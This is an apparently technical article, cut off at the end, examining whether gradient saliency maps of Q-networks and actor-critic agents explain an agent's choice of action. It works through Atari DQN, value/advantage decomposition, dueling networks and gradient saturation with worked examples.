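# Do gradient saliency maps of Q-networks show what drives an agent's choice of action?

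## What does a gradient saliency map of a Q-network compute?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Many such agents take only images as input and use a neural network with more than a million learned weights to turn each image into a choice of action. Nobody can tell from the weights why the network chose an action. A saliency map is one attempt to explain the choice by marking, on a picture laid over the input, the pixels that most affect the network's output. The gradient saliency map, an early form that takes little compute, uses a derivative to find these pixels. People often read it as a record of what the agent was looking at when it acted. Whether that reading is justified depends first on which quantity is differentiated.

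### Q-values and the greedy rule

At each time step, an agent receives an observation *s*, takes an action *a* and receives a reward *r*. It aims to maximise the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a point scored a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point scored now.

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. A Q-network is a neural network that estimates these values. Suppose that in Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the network outputs 5.1 for moving left, 5.3 for moving right and 5.0 for staying put. The greedy rule takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the paddle moves right. During training the agent also sometimes takes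 a random action to explore, but people who ask why an agent did something are normally asking about the greedy action.

Training pushes each Q-value towards the reward that followed the action plus the discounted best Q-value of the next state, without labels for the correct action. A Q-value is therefore a forecast of reward, and Huber, Limmer and André (2021) warn in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* against treating it as the agent's confidence in an action.

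### The standard Atari network

Most experiments with saliency maps of game-playing agents use Atari 2600 games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained one network design on seven of these games, with the screen as its only view of the game. They converted each 210 by 160 colour frame to grey, shrank it, cropped it to an 84 by 84 square over the playing area, and stacked the last four results so that the input would show motion, such as which way a ball is travelling. Because the agent sees only every fourth frame, the stack covers 16 game frames (*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2019). The input is 84 × 84 × 4, or 28,224 numbers.

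The standard version of the deep Q-network (DQN) dates from 2015, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes its layers. The first three are convolutional. Each slides a set of small filters across its input, applying the same weights at every position. The first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, the second has 64 of 4 by 4, and the third has 64 of 3 by 3. Next come a layer of 512 units and a linear output layer with one number per action. Between layers, a rectifier (ReLU) passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. Two textbooks, *Learning to Play* (2026) and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still teach DQN through the Atari games.

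One pass through a Q-network gives the Q-values of all the actions, of which Atari games have between 3 and 18. The agent compares these values after the last layer and chooses the action with the highest one. No output unit represents this decision, so a gradient saliency map has to use the derivative of something else.

### From derivative to picture

The method comes from image classification. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels. There the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive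 Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write out the same step for a Q-network. For an observation s₀ and an action *a*, the gradient saliency map gives input pixel *i* the value

Mᵢ = |∂Q(s, a) / ∂sᵢ|, evaluated at s = s₀.

If Mᵢ is 2, changing the brightness of pixel i by a tiny amount δ changes the Q-value by about 2δ. The pixel's current brightness is not a separate term in the formula, so a patch of empty black background can have as high a saliency value as a ball or a spaceship.

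Producing the picture takes six steps:

1. Run the frame stack forward through the network and keep the intermediate values.
2. Choose one output.
3. Apply the chain rule backwards from that output to the input, with the weights fixed.
4. Take absolute values and decide what to do with the four frames.
5. Rescale the numbers to a range a screen can show.
6. Lay the result over the game image.

Every step in making a saliency map except the forward and backward passes requires judgement, and the choice of output matters most. Li and colleagues use the Q-value of the greedy action, but an equally valid map exists for every other action. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) describes its maps as showing which pixels most affect the network's "value prediction", without specifying which action's value. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score instead of the class probability,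 which depends on all the scores and can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. This is sensible for finding the dog in a photograph. But a map of a single Q-value also leaves out the alternatives, and explaining why the paddle went right and not left requires knowing how the pixels affect the values of both actions.

During backpropagation, a ReLU passes the derivative through only if its unit was active in the forward pass. Two almost identical frames can activate different units, so their saliency maps may differ sharply.

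Taking absolute values discards the sign, so a strong mark on an enemy doesn't show whether the Q-value rises or falls when that pixel brightens. A stack of frames also produces one gradient map per frame, so the researcher must choose how to display them. For images with three colour channels, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest magnitude at each position. In a frame stack, where each channel is a different moment, the same method can leave marks where the ball was up to a dozen game frames earlier. Showing only the newest frame's map gives a tidier picture but hides any sensitivity to the older positions, which the network needs to infer speed.

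Rescaling can mislead in a less obvious way. If the software divides each map by its own maximum, every frame has a spot at full brightness, even when all its derivatives are close to zero. Separately rescaled maps therefore can't show whether the output was more sensitive at one moment than at another. A fixed scale for the whole video preserves differences in magnitude between frames but leaves many frames nearly blank.

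The way saliency is overlaid on the game frame also affects which marks stand out. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) put the grey frame in the green and blue channels of a colour image and the saliency in the red channel. Full saliency therefore looks white on a white object but pure red on a black background, so the eye goes to the background first. Cropping also limits which parts of the screen can be marked. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata, in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, note that their preprocessing removes the score display from most games. Wang et al. and Zahavy et al. kept the display, and both report saliency on it.

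### From photographs to games

Saliency maps of photographs can be checked against the known positions of objects. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, although their network had been trained only on labels such as "dog", not positions. For 46.4% of the images, none of their five guesses was correct, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which was trained on positions. So the maps tended to highlight the object. This check required people to draw the correct boxes beforehand, which they can't do for an agent's reason for moving left in a game.

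Zahavy and colleagues credit Wang and colleagues with introducing saliency maps to Q-networks. Wang's group used the maps to illustrate a network with separate parts for estimating the value of a state and the advantage of each action. Zahavy's group built a viewer that plots 120,000 recorded game states as dots, and clicking a dot shows the game frame with its saliency map. They also used the maps to draw conclusions about what their agents had learned, which relies on the derivative much more heavily than illustrating a network does.

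Most work that explains agents with saliency maps now uses methods other than the plain gradient. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers the literature up to 2024, Saulières (2026) counts 32 such works. Fifteen use attention modules (parts of the network that weight regions of the image), ten use perturbation, and seven use gradients. Four of those seven use Grad-CAM, a related method that produces coarser maps than the plain gradient.

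### Related maps

Guided backpropagation modifies the plain gradient's backward pass. Both methods block the backward signal at rectifiers whose units were inactive in the forward pass, but guided backpropagation also blocks negative signals at the other rectifiers. Its maps are cleaner, though researchers dispute whether they still depend on what the network learned.

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer, usually the last. It averages the derivatives over each of that layer's feature maps (the grids of values its filters produce) and uses the averages as weights to sum the maps. It then stretches the sum to the size of the screen. The last convolutional layer of the standard Atari network has only 7 by 7 positions, so the result is a set of soft blobs. Weitkamp and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to an actor-critic agent, which has one output for choosing actions and another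 for valuing the state.

Perturbation maps need no derivative. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covers parts of a photograph with a grey patch and records how the classifier's output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) blur a small region instead, reasoning that a grey patch would add edges. They score each location by half the squared change in the output. Their agents were also actor-critic, so their results apply to Q-networks only by analogy.

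Object maps apply the idea to whole objects. Li and colleagues locate each object by matching it against template images, paint over it with the background colour and subtract the new Q-value from the old one. The difference keeps its sign, so a positive number means that the object's presence raises the Q-value. In their Ms. Pac-Man example, the pixel map highlights a vague region, while the object map gives a number for each object in the maze.

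### Three questions put to one map

Readers bring at least three questions to the same red patches, and the questions need different evidence.

A gradient saliency map shows, by definition, which pixels a Q-network's output is locally sensitive to. Anyone with the network and the frame can check this by brightening one pixel very slightly, running the network again and comparing the outputs. The map covers a single output in a single frame, and only for small changes to the pixels.

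Another question is which pixels would change the chosen action if someone altered them. The agent prefers action *a* to action *b* when Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) is positive. A pixel that raises both Q-values by the same amount can be bright on either action's map without affecting which of the two the agent prefers. To test whether pixels affect the choice, an experimenter has to alter them by a realistic amount, recompute every Q-value and check whether a different action now has the highest one. The altered image should also be one that the game could produce, since a network's response to an impossible screen may have little to do with how it plays. Saulières lists five works that instead construct a counterfactual state, a near copy of the current one in which the agent would have acted differently.

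The most ambitious question is whether the agent has learned to use concepts such as the ball, the enemy or the score. A saliency map that highlights the ball's pixels is equally consistent with a network that tracks the ball and one that responds to any small bright dot. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to add, remove, move or recolour the object in many states, keep the rest of the scene the same, and check whether the agent behaves as it would if it used the concept.

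In Seaquest the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and picks up divers. Zahavy and colleagues infer from saliency maps of three frames that their agent never understood the idea of collecting divers and sometimes took one for an enemy. Each frame contains a diver. In one the map marks the diver while the agent shoots at it, in another it marks both the diver and an enemy, and in the last it leaves the diver unmarked. The inference may well be right, but the mark on the diver would look much the same if the network treated it as an enemy, as treasure or as an obstacle to steer around. Better support comes from their other results, which show that available divers did not raise the agent's value estimates and that the agent never collected more than two.

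### Faithfulness

A saliency map is faithful to the degree that it marks the inputs that the network's output depends on, whether or not people find the map plausible. Huber and colleagues call this property fidelity. Faithfulness is always relative to a chosen output and a kind of change, so a gradient map can show exactly how one Q-value responds to small input changes and still be a poor guide to which changes would make the agent choose a different action.

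Plausibility is far easier to measure than faithfulness, which may be why researchers have mostly judged saliency maps of reinforcement learning agents by showing the maps to people. Huber and colleagues object that such studies might capture only how convincing a map looks. They raise a related objection to a chess test by Puri and colleagues, who compared the pieces a map marked with the pieces human experts considered important. This test measures agreement with the experts, so a faithful map would have scored badly if the agent had relied on a piece they ignored.

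## Does the gradient of a Q-value describe the action or the state?

Gradient saliency maps of Q-networks usually show the gradient of the greedy action's Q-value, but most of that value may reflect reward the agent would get whatever it does next. In Seaquest, for example, a submarine with plenty of oxygen and no enemies nearby has good prospects whether it moves left or right. The map therefore highlights both the pixels relevant to those prospects and the pixels relevant to the next move, without distinguishing between them.

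### Splitting the gradient

The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the state value, so

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a),

and because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives,

∂Q(s, a)/∂sᵢ = ∂V(s)/∂sᵢ + ∂A(s, a)/∂sᵢ

for every pixel *i*. The state-value term is identical for all actions. If a pixel affects which action has the highest Q-value, that effect has to be in the advantage term.

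For the greedy action, the advantage term vanishes. A greedy agent's state value is its highest Q-value, so V(s) = Q(s, a\*), where a\* is the greedy action, and A(s, a\*) = 0. Unless two actions tie exactly, a\* also stays greedy in every image close enough to *s*. Its advantage is then zero throughout that neighbourhood, and so is the derivative of its advantage. What remains is

∂Q(s, a\*)/∂sᵢ = ∂V(s)/∂sᵢ.

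The usual map of the greedy action's Q-value, which Li and colleagues also use, is therefore a map of the state value. It is useful for showing which pixels affect how much reward the agent expects, but captioning it "why the agent moved left" is a mistake.

### A score display and a car

Suppose a driving game has only two inputs: the reading x₁ on a score display, and the sideways position x₂ of a car ahead, positive if the car is to the right and negative if it is to the left. A Q-network has learned

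Q(left) = 10x₁ + 0.2x₂
Q(right) = 10x₁ − 0.2x₂.

With x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.1, the Q-values are 15.02 for left and 14.98 for right, so the agent steers left. The raw map for left gives the score a weight of 10 and the car a weight of 0.2, a ratio of 50 to 1. If the software rescales the map so that the score has the maximum brightness of 255, the car gets a brightness of 5, which is too dim to notice.

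Yet only the car affects the choice. The Q-value difference is

Q(left) − Q(right) = 0.4x₂,

which does not contain x₁ at all. Set the score to zero or to a hundred and the agent still steers left. Move the car from 0.1 to −0.1 and it steers right, although Q(left) has fallen by only 0.04.

Looking at the map for the other action doesn't help. The derivatives of Q(right) are 10 and −0.2, so once the software takes absolute values, the map for right is identical to the map for left. Subtracting one map from the other gives a blank image, because the absolute values have removed the sign that made the car matter. Subtracting the Q-values first, then differentiating, then taking absolute values gives 0 for the score and 0.4 for the car. This takes a single backward pass, just like the ordinary map.

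Any method that rates pixels by their effect on a single Q-value has this problem, including Li and colleagues' object maps. In this example, setting the score to zero lowers Q(left) by 15, while setting the car's position to zero lowers it by 0.02, so the object map favours the score over the car's position even more heavily than the gradient does.

### How much of a Q-value depends on the action?

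The example's Q-values are scaled to match those of a real network. Wang and colleagues trained a standard single-stream network on Seaquest and found that, averaged over the states it visited, the action gap was about 0.04 and the state value was about 15. Their concern was with learning, since a little noise in the updates can reorder actions whose values are this close and make the agent's behaviour switch abruptly.

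A gap this small isn't surprising, because the Q-values being compared are for the same policy after the first action. That action lasts four game frames, and the agent can often make up for a poor one at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.99, receiving a reward of 1 four steps late reduces its discounted value by about 0.04. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) gives a Seaquest example in which the network predicts the reward at each future time step separately. The predictions for firing and for doing nothing differ by one positive and one negative spike, because firing brings the reward sooner and waiting brings it later. After that the two predictions converge. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes a general tendency for each action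 to affect a smaller part of the outcome as tasks grow more complex, which makes it harder for an agent to rank its actions correctly.

The Seaquest averages still don't show that the state value dominates the map, because they measure the sizes of values, while saliency depends on slopes. An advantage of 0.04 could change steeply from one image to the next while a state value of 15 hardly changed. The averages also hide moments when a wrong move is fatal and the gap may be large. And Seaquest has 18 actions, some of which probably lead to nearly the same result, so the second-best action may be a close variant of the best one, while a different kind of action has a much lower value. To find out how much of a particular map comes from the state value, someone would have to compute the gradient of the difference between the actions' Q-values in the same frame and compare it with the map.

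### Adding the same amount to every Q-value

A more general argument reaches the same conclusion without any numbers. Take a Q-network and add some function f(s) of the image to all its outputs:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + f(s).

The actions keep the same order under Q′, so a greedy agent makes the same choices as before. But every raw map changes, because each derivative gains the term ∂f/∂sᵢ. If *f* is a thousand times the brightness of the top-left pixel, that pixel will dominate the map of every action. If *f* is −10x₁, the score disappears from the maps in the driving example. Because *f* cancels in the difference between two actions' Q-values, the gradient of that difference is the same for both networks.

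Image classifiers have a related problem. A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores zᵢ into probabilities, exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out that this amount can be any function of the image, so a logit's gradient can take any form while the network's probabilities and training loss stay the same. They conclude that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own", and they list the methods that use them, including that of Simonyan and colleagues, from which Q-network maps descend.

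Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG19, a network trained on the ImageNet photographs. They summed the activations in the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by ten and added the result to every class score. In Grad-CAM maps computed from the raw scores, the highlighted area moved to the upper left corner, whether the class was soccer ball or dog, while in maps computed from the probabilities it stayed where it had been. Further training would not correct this, because the added term has no effect on the loss. Their companion paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), adds that even without tampering, two ordinary training runs could produce the same probabilities with very different raw-score gradients.

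The parallel with classifiers weakens here because Q-networks have less freedom. Adding the same amount to every output doesn't change a classifier's loss, but a Q-network's training compares each output with the reward that followed. For Q′ to fit its training targets as well as Q does, *f*(s) would have to equal γ times the expected value of *f* in the next state, for every state and action. The only bounded function that satisfies this is zero. So in a well-trained Q-network the shared part of the gradient isn't arbitrary. It reflects the network's forecast of reward, which can be accurate or inaccurate. The argument about *f* shows only that the shared part is no evidence about the choice of action.

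Even accurate Q-networks that always choose the same actions can still have different maps. Programmers sometimes speed up learning by adding a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent goes from state *s* to state *s′*, where Φ is a rough, hand-written measure of progress. If Φ is zero once the game is over, the discounted bonuses from state *s* to the end of the game add up to −Φ(s), because all the other terms cancel. The bonus therefore lowers every action's Q-value in *s* by the same amount, Φ(s). An agent trained with the bonus and one trained without it can both predict their own rewards perfectly and choose the same action in every state, but their raw maps will still differ by the gradient of Φ.

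Srinivas and Fleuret also suggest that the gradients of ordinary classifiers look sensible, even though they could look like anything, because the logits also model what images of each class look like. In experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, training that strengthened this model made the gradients clearer and more explanatory, and training that weakened it did the opposite. A dog-shaped mark on a saliency map may therefore reflect what dogs look like more than how the network tells a dog from a wolf. The result doesn't transfer directly to Q-networks, because Q-values aren't models of this kind, but it is a reason not to treat a clear map as proof that the marked pixels determine the network's choice.

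### The dueling network

If a network output the state value and the advantages separately, one could map them separately. Wang and colleagues' dueling network has roughly this form. It uses the convolutional layers of the standard Atari network, then splits into two streams, each with its own layer of 512 units. The value stream outputs one number, V̂(s), and the advantage stream outputs one number per action, Â(s, a). The network then combines these into Q-values and is trained like any other Q-network.

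Simply adding the streams would not force them to do different jobs. One could add 5 to V̂, subtract 5 from every Â, and get the same Q-values, so the Q-values don't determine either stream. Wang and colleagues consider two ways to pin them down. The first (equation 8 in their paper) subtracts the largest advantage:

Q(s, a) = V̂(s) + [Â(s, a) − maxₐ′ Â(s, a′)].

The second (equation 9) subtracts the average over the available actions:

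Q(s, a) = V̂(s) + [Â(s, a) − meanₐ′ Â(s, a′)].

Subtracting the maximum makes the bracket zero for the greedy action and makes V̂ the highest Q-value, as the definition of the state value requires. Subtracting the average makes V̂ the mean of the Q-values, which is a little lower. Wang and colleagues preferred the average because it made training more stable, and used it in all their experiments.

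The dueling network was designed to improve learning rather than saliency maps. In a single-stream network, each training example adjusts the output for one action. In a dueling network, it also adjusts V̂, which all the actions share. The dueling network beat a comparable single-stream network on 43 of 57 Atari games. In a small maze whose correct Q-values could be calculated, the two designs learned about equally fast with 5 actions, but the dueling network learned faster with 5 or 15 additional actions that did nothing.

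They then made gradient maps of both streams in Enduro, a racing game in which the player overtakes other cars. The value map marks the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map is nearly empty in a frame with no cars ahead, but marks the car in another frame where one is directly in front. These maps fit the decomposition, because a car on the horizon affects future reward but doesn't yet favour left or right, while a car about to hit the player does. However, the evidence is only two frames chosen as illustrations, and the contrast between the empty map and the marked one is informative only if both use the same brightness scale.

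Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, mapped the two streams of their own dueling agents, mostly with guided backpropagation. They recommend scaling brightness over the whole video when comparing streams. During development, the comparison exposed a fault in one agent that its score had not revealed. The agent was scoring more than 3,000 points, about as well as a similar agent without the fault, but the gradients of its value stream were strong and chaotic, and only the advantage stream seemed to have learned anything. The researchers found two programming errors, a wrongly connected layer in the value stream and a mistake where the streams merged. The agent could still play well because the ranking of the actions depends only on the advantage stream, as Wang and colleagues note. A map of its Q-values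 would have combined the chaotic value gradients with those of the stream that determined its moves.

### Does the advantage stream solve the problem?

A separate advantage output is not enough to show what drives the choice of action. If the network subtracts the maximum advantage, the greedy action's advantage is always zero. Its gradient is then also zero, except at exact ties, so the saliency map is blank. The blank map is correct, because this advantage compares the greedy action with itself, and the difference is zero for any input.

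Wang and colleagues avoided blank maps by differentiating the raw output of the advantage stream, Â(s, a\*), before any subtraction. But the raw output can include a term that depends only on the state, which brings back the earlier difficulty. Adding any function h(s) to all the raw outputs raises both their maximum and their average by h(s), so subtracting either one removes it. In the driving example, the value stream could output 10x₁ while the advantage stream output 7x₁ + 0.2x₂ for left and 7x₁ − 0.2x₂ for right. Subtracting the average would still give the original Q-values, but the raw advantage map for left would weight the score 35 times as heavily as the car.

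Here the comparison with classifiers is exact. Adding h(s) changes no Q-value, so the training loss doesn't push h(s) toward zero. The Enduro maps suggest that the shared part was small in at least one frame, since the advantage map was nearly empty where the value map marked the road and the score. The network's design doesn't guarantee this for other frames or games.

The simple repair is to subtract the average before differentiating. The result, Q(s, a) minus the mean Q-value, contains no shared part, and anyone can compute it for an ordinary Q-network without separate streams. Its drawback is that the average counts every action equally, including those the agent would never take. Suppose the driver can also brake, with

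Q(brake) = 10x₁ − 3x₃,

where x₃ = 1 means that another car is close behind. Braking is worth only 12, so the real contest is between left and right. The average of the three Q-values is 10x₁ − x₃, and subtracting it from Q(left) leaves 0.2x₂ + x₃. The map now gives the car behind five times the weight of the car ahead. The car behind does explain why the agent isn't braking, but it has nothing to do with why the agent went left and not right.

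### Naming the alternative

A clear answer therefore has to specify which alternative the explanation is about. *BXRL* (2026) summarises a similar finding about explanation in general from philosophy and psychology, that people who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P rather than Q?" A good answer cites a cause in the history of P that is missing from the history of Q. A Q-value difference filters pixels in a similar way, because whatever contributes equally to both Q-values cancels.

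*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) explains this difference. The agent predicts meaningful quantities for each action, then computes Q-values from them. To explain why the agent prefers *a* to *b*, the method divides Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) among the predicted quantities. It uses integrated gradients, which add up derivatives along a path from a baseline (here, the quantities predicted for *b*) to the input (those predicted for *a*). The contributions must add up to the whole difference. Any value common to both actions cancels out, so it can't mislead the reader. However, the explanation is in terms of the predicted quantities, so it doesn't show which pixels mattered.

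Another option is to turn the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and differentiate the chosen action's probability. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) allows either the Q-value or its softmax version as the quantity to explain, as though the choice were a minor one. For the two-action driving example the choice decides everything:

| Quantity differentiated | Weight on the score | Weight on the car ahead |
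|---|---|---|
| Q(left), the greedy action | 10 | 0.2 |
| Q(right) | 10 | 0.2 |
| Advantage of left, maximum subtracted | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of left, average subtracted | 0 | 0.2 |
| Q(left) − Q(right) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Softmax probability of left | 0 | 0.1 |

With braking included, the softmax map gives the car ahead nearly three times the weight of the car behind, because an action with a low Q-value has a low probability and so has little effect on the map. That is closer to what a reader wants than the plain average. But a greedy agent doesn't use a softmax, and multiplying all the rewards by ten would change the map without changing the agent's choices. The Q-value difference has no such adjustable setting. It also gives an estimate of how far an input must move to change the decision. Dividing the difference by its slope, 0.04/0.4, gives 0.1, which is exactly how far the car must move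 for left and right to tie. In a real network, the estimate holds only while the slope stays roughly constant.

Researchers have also addressed this distinction in other ways. Huber and colleagues' Atari benchmark scores saliency maps separately against the Q-value and the advantage. Puri and colleagues' perturbation method, SARFA, is designed to pick out changes specific to the chosen action.

### Agents with a separate actor

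Actor-critic agents choose actions using the actor's probability for each action, rather than by comparing Q-values. The critic estimates V(s) or Q(s, a) so that training can reinforce actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the critic a learned measuring instrument, not a second agent. After training, the programmer could delete the critic's output without changing how the agent plays. A saliency map of the critic therefore describes a forecast that isn't used to choose actions.

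The two maps can look very different. Greydanus and colleagues made perturbation maps of both the actor and critic outputs of their Atari agents. In Breakout, a trained agent can score many points by opening a tunnel at the side of the brick wall and bouncing the ball behind it. The critic's map came to highlight the upper left corner, where the tunnel goes, while the actor's map highlighted the ball and the paddle. The highlight in the corner appeared within 20 frames of the critic's map being almost blank and lasted for the next 70 frames. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted an alien as the agent began to aim at it, while the critic's map highlighted the alien later, when the shot was about to earn a reward. Someone who saw only the critic's map could have thought the agent chose its target later than it did.

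Even the actor's map includes a part shared by all actions. Greydanus and colleagues measured the change in the actor's logits rather than its probabilities because this gave sharper pictures. If blurring a region raises all six logits in Space Invaders by 1, their formula gives that region a saliency of 3 (half the sum of the six squared changes), although the probability of every action is unchanged.

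Gradient maps of the value and the policy can agree when the same object determines both how well the agent is doing and what it should do. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) shows maps of both outputs for a simple shooting task, and they cluster around the monster. This is expected, because shooting the monster is the whole task and its position determines where to aim.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why the two outputs might need different information. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. Correct decisions earn more than mistakes, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. If the agent always decides correctly, its expected reward depends on how many parts remain. The most compact representation that lets a critic predict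 this reward perfectly need not record whether the current part is defective. An actor restricted to that representation could do no better than reject every part to keep the episode going. A faithful saliency map of such a critic could highlight the queue of waiting parts but not the part being inspected.

They also measured the difference in agents trained on Procgen, a set of 16 games. Using PPO, a common actor-critic algorithm, they compared separate actor and critic networks with one shared network. The separate actor's internal features held 23% more information than the shared network's about which action the agent had taken between two consecutive frames, and the separate critic's held 48% less. Information about future reward rose by 41% in the critic, but it also rose by 37% in the actor, apparently because the critic's influence during training led the agent to collect experience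 that contained more of it. The study covers only agents that learn from their current policy's own experience. Q-networks usually learn from stored experience as well, and Garcin and colleagues leave such methods to future work.

### A Q-function that nearly ignored the action

In all these cases the network had learned something about the advantage, though the advantage was small or hard to isolate. In *Digi-Q*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a Q-function that had learned very little. Their agent operates an Android phone by clicking and typing. There are far too many possible clicks and phrases to give each action its own output, so the Q-function takes the screenshot and a proposed action as input and returns a single value. To save computation, they trained only a small network on top of fixed features from a large pretrained model.

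If those features hold little information about the action, the small network can reduce much of its error by learning how promising each screen is and ignoring the proposed action. Q(s, a) then turns into V(s). Bai and colleagues report that the values from a version built on BLIP-2 and BERT, an image model and a language model, approximately matched a state-only value and hardly changed with the action. A version built on an unmodified vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5, did somewhat better. It gave different actions different values but could not distinguish clicks in different places. Elsewhere in the paper they attribute the collapse to the unmodified model, so it isn't entirely clear which version was worse. They fixed the problem by first training the vision-language model to predict whether an action would noticeably change the screen, which made its features depend on the action.

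Bai and colleagues made no gradient maps, but if Q(s, a) is close to V(s) for every action and every nearby screen, the gradient map will be almost the same for every action. Such a map may be perfectly faithful and still show almost nothing about the choice between actions. One can detect this by holding the screen fixed and measuring how much the Q-value changes across several actions.

The policy was also a separate network, trained to imitate the action that the Q-function ranked best out of 16 proposals, if that action had a positive advantage. Ranking requires only small differences in Q-value. On a test set of shopping tasks, the policy trained with the BLIP-2 and BERT version succeeded 47.6% of the time, compared with 31.9% for the unmodified LLaVA version, 58.0% for the full method and 25.0% for the policy that had supplied the data. The report of a near-collapse is based on a few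 example screens, so it may overstate the problem. If it is right, the slight remaining sensitivity to actions was enough to train a much better policy, but a raw map of that Q-function would have shown almost none of it.

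## When does a gradient mislead about what the network uses?

Even the gradient of the Q-value difference D = Q(left) − Q(right) measures only the effect of very small pixel changes. People who ask why an agent went left usually want to know whether a larger change, such as removing an enemy, would make D negative and send the agent right. The gradient reliably predicts the effect of a larger change only if it stays roughly constant between the original image and the changed one, and in a deep network it often doesn't.

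### A missed cause and a false alarm

Take a network with a single input *x* and

D = min(1, x) − 0.5.

At *x* = 2, D is 0.5 and the agent goes left. Changing *x* slightly doesn't change D, so the gradient is zero and a saliency map leaves *x* unmarked. But setting *x* to 0 lowers D to −0.5, and the agent goes right. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use the same function without the constant to argue that gradients are a poor way to divide credit among inputs. They write it as 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which a network with one rectifier can compute.

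The opposite error occurs with

D = 5 + 0.1 sin(100x).

The derivative of D is 10 cos(100x), which reaches 10, so *x* can look very important. But D always lies between 4.9 and 5.1, so no value of *x* makes the agent go right. Dividing D by its slope gave exactly the right answer for the car in the driving game. In this example, where the slope is 10, the same calculation wrongly predicts that changing *x* by 0.5 would make the two actions tie.

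### How this happens in real networks

A function is saturated where it is flat, as min(1, x) is above 1. In a ReLU network, flat stretches come from inactive units. The standard Atari network has 21,632 ReLUs, and a pixel connected to the output only through inactive ones has a derivative of zero. For example, a unit might activate only when several neighbouring pixels brighten together into the shape of an enemy. On an empty patch of screen the unit is inactive, and brightening one pixel slightly won't activate it, so the gradient through it is zero, even if a whole enemy there would make the agent turn round.

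Redundant cues also cause saturation. Let D = min(1, x₁ + x₂) − 0.5, with both inputs at 1. Removing either input leaves D at 0.5, while removing both lowers it to −0.5. The gradient is zero for both inputs, and deleting them one at a time also shows no effect. When the network needs two inputs jointly, the map can highlight only one of them. If D = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.5, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, setting either input to zero changes the action, but only x₁ has a nonzero derivative.

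Gradients that vary rapidly can highlight pixels that matter little to the network's output. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually added noise to a photograph, too little for a person to notice. The classifier labelled the image correctly throughout, but the derivatives for one pixel changed considerably, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. They point out that ordinary training gives no reason to expect derivatives to vary smoothly.

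A gradient map can also rank inputs wrongly when D is perfectly linear, because it rates pixels singly while people think about objects. Suppose an enemy covers 100 pixels of brightness 1, another pixel *y* also has brightness 1, and

D = 0.01(x₁ + … + x₁₀₀) + 0.1y − 0.55.

In the saliency map, *y* is ten times as bright as any pixel of the enemy. Setting *y* to zero lowers D from 0.55 to 0.45 and does not change the action, but removing the enemy lowers D to −0.45 and does change it.

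Most single-pixel changes also could not occur in a game. When a ball moves, some pixels darken while others brighten. The gradient estimates the effect on the network's output as the sum of each pixel's derivative times its change, so the contributions of pixels with large derivatives may cancel. A map of absolute values lacks the signs needed for this sum. Even the signed sum extrapolates from tiny changes in pixel values to large ones, because objects move by whole pixels.

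*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) gives an example in which the mechanism is fully known. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari 2600 console in differentiable software. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is exactly zero because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number. When they interpolated smoothly between neighbouring positions, the whole gradient for pushing right fell on the cannon. The experiment studied the console rather than a trained agent, but it shows that a gradient can be zero even when the input has an obvious effect on the output.

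### What Q-learning leaves undetermined

Q-learning adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error

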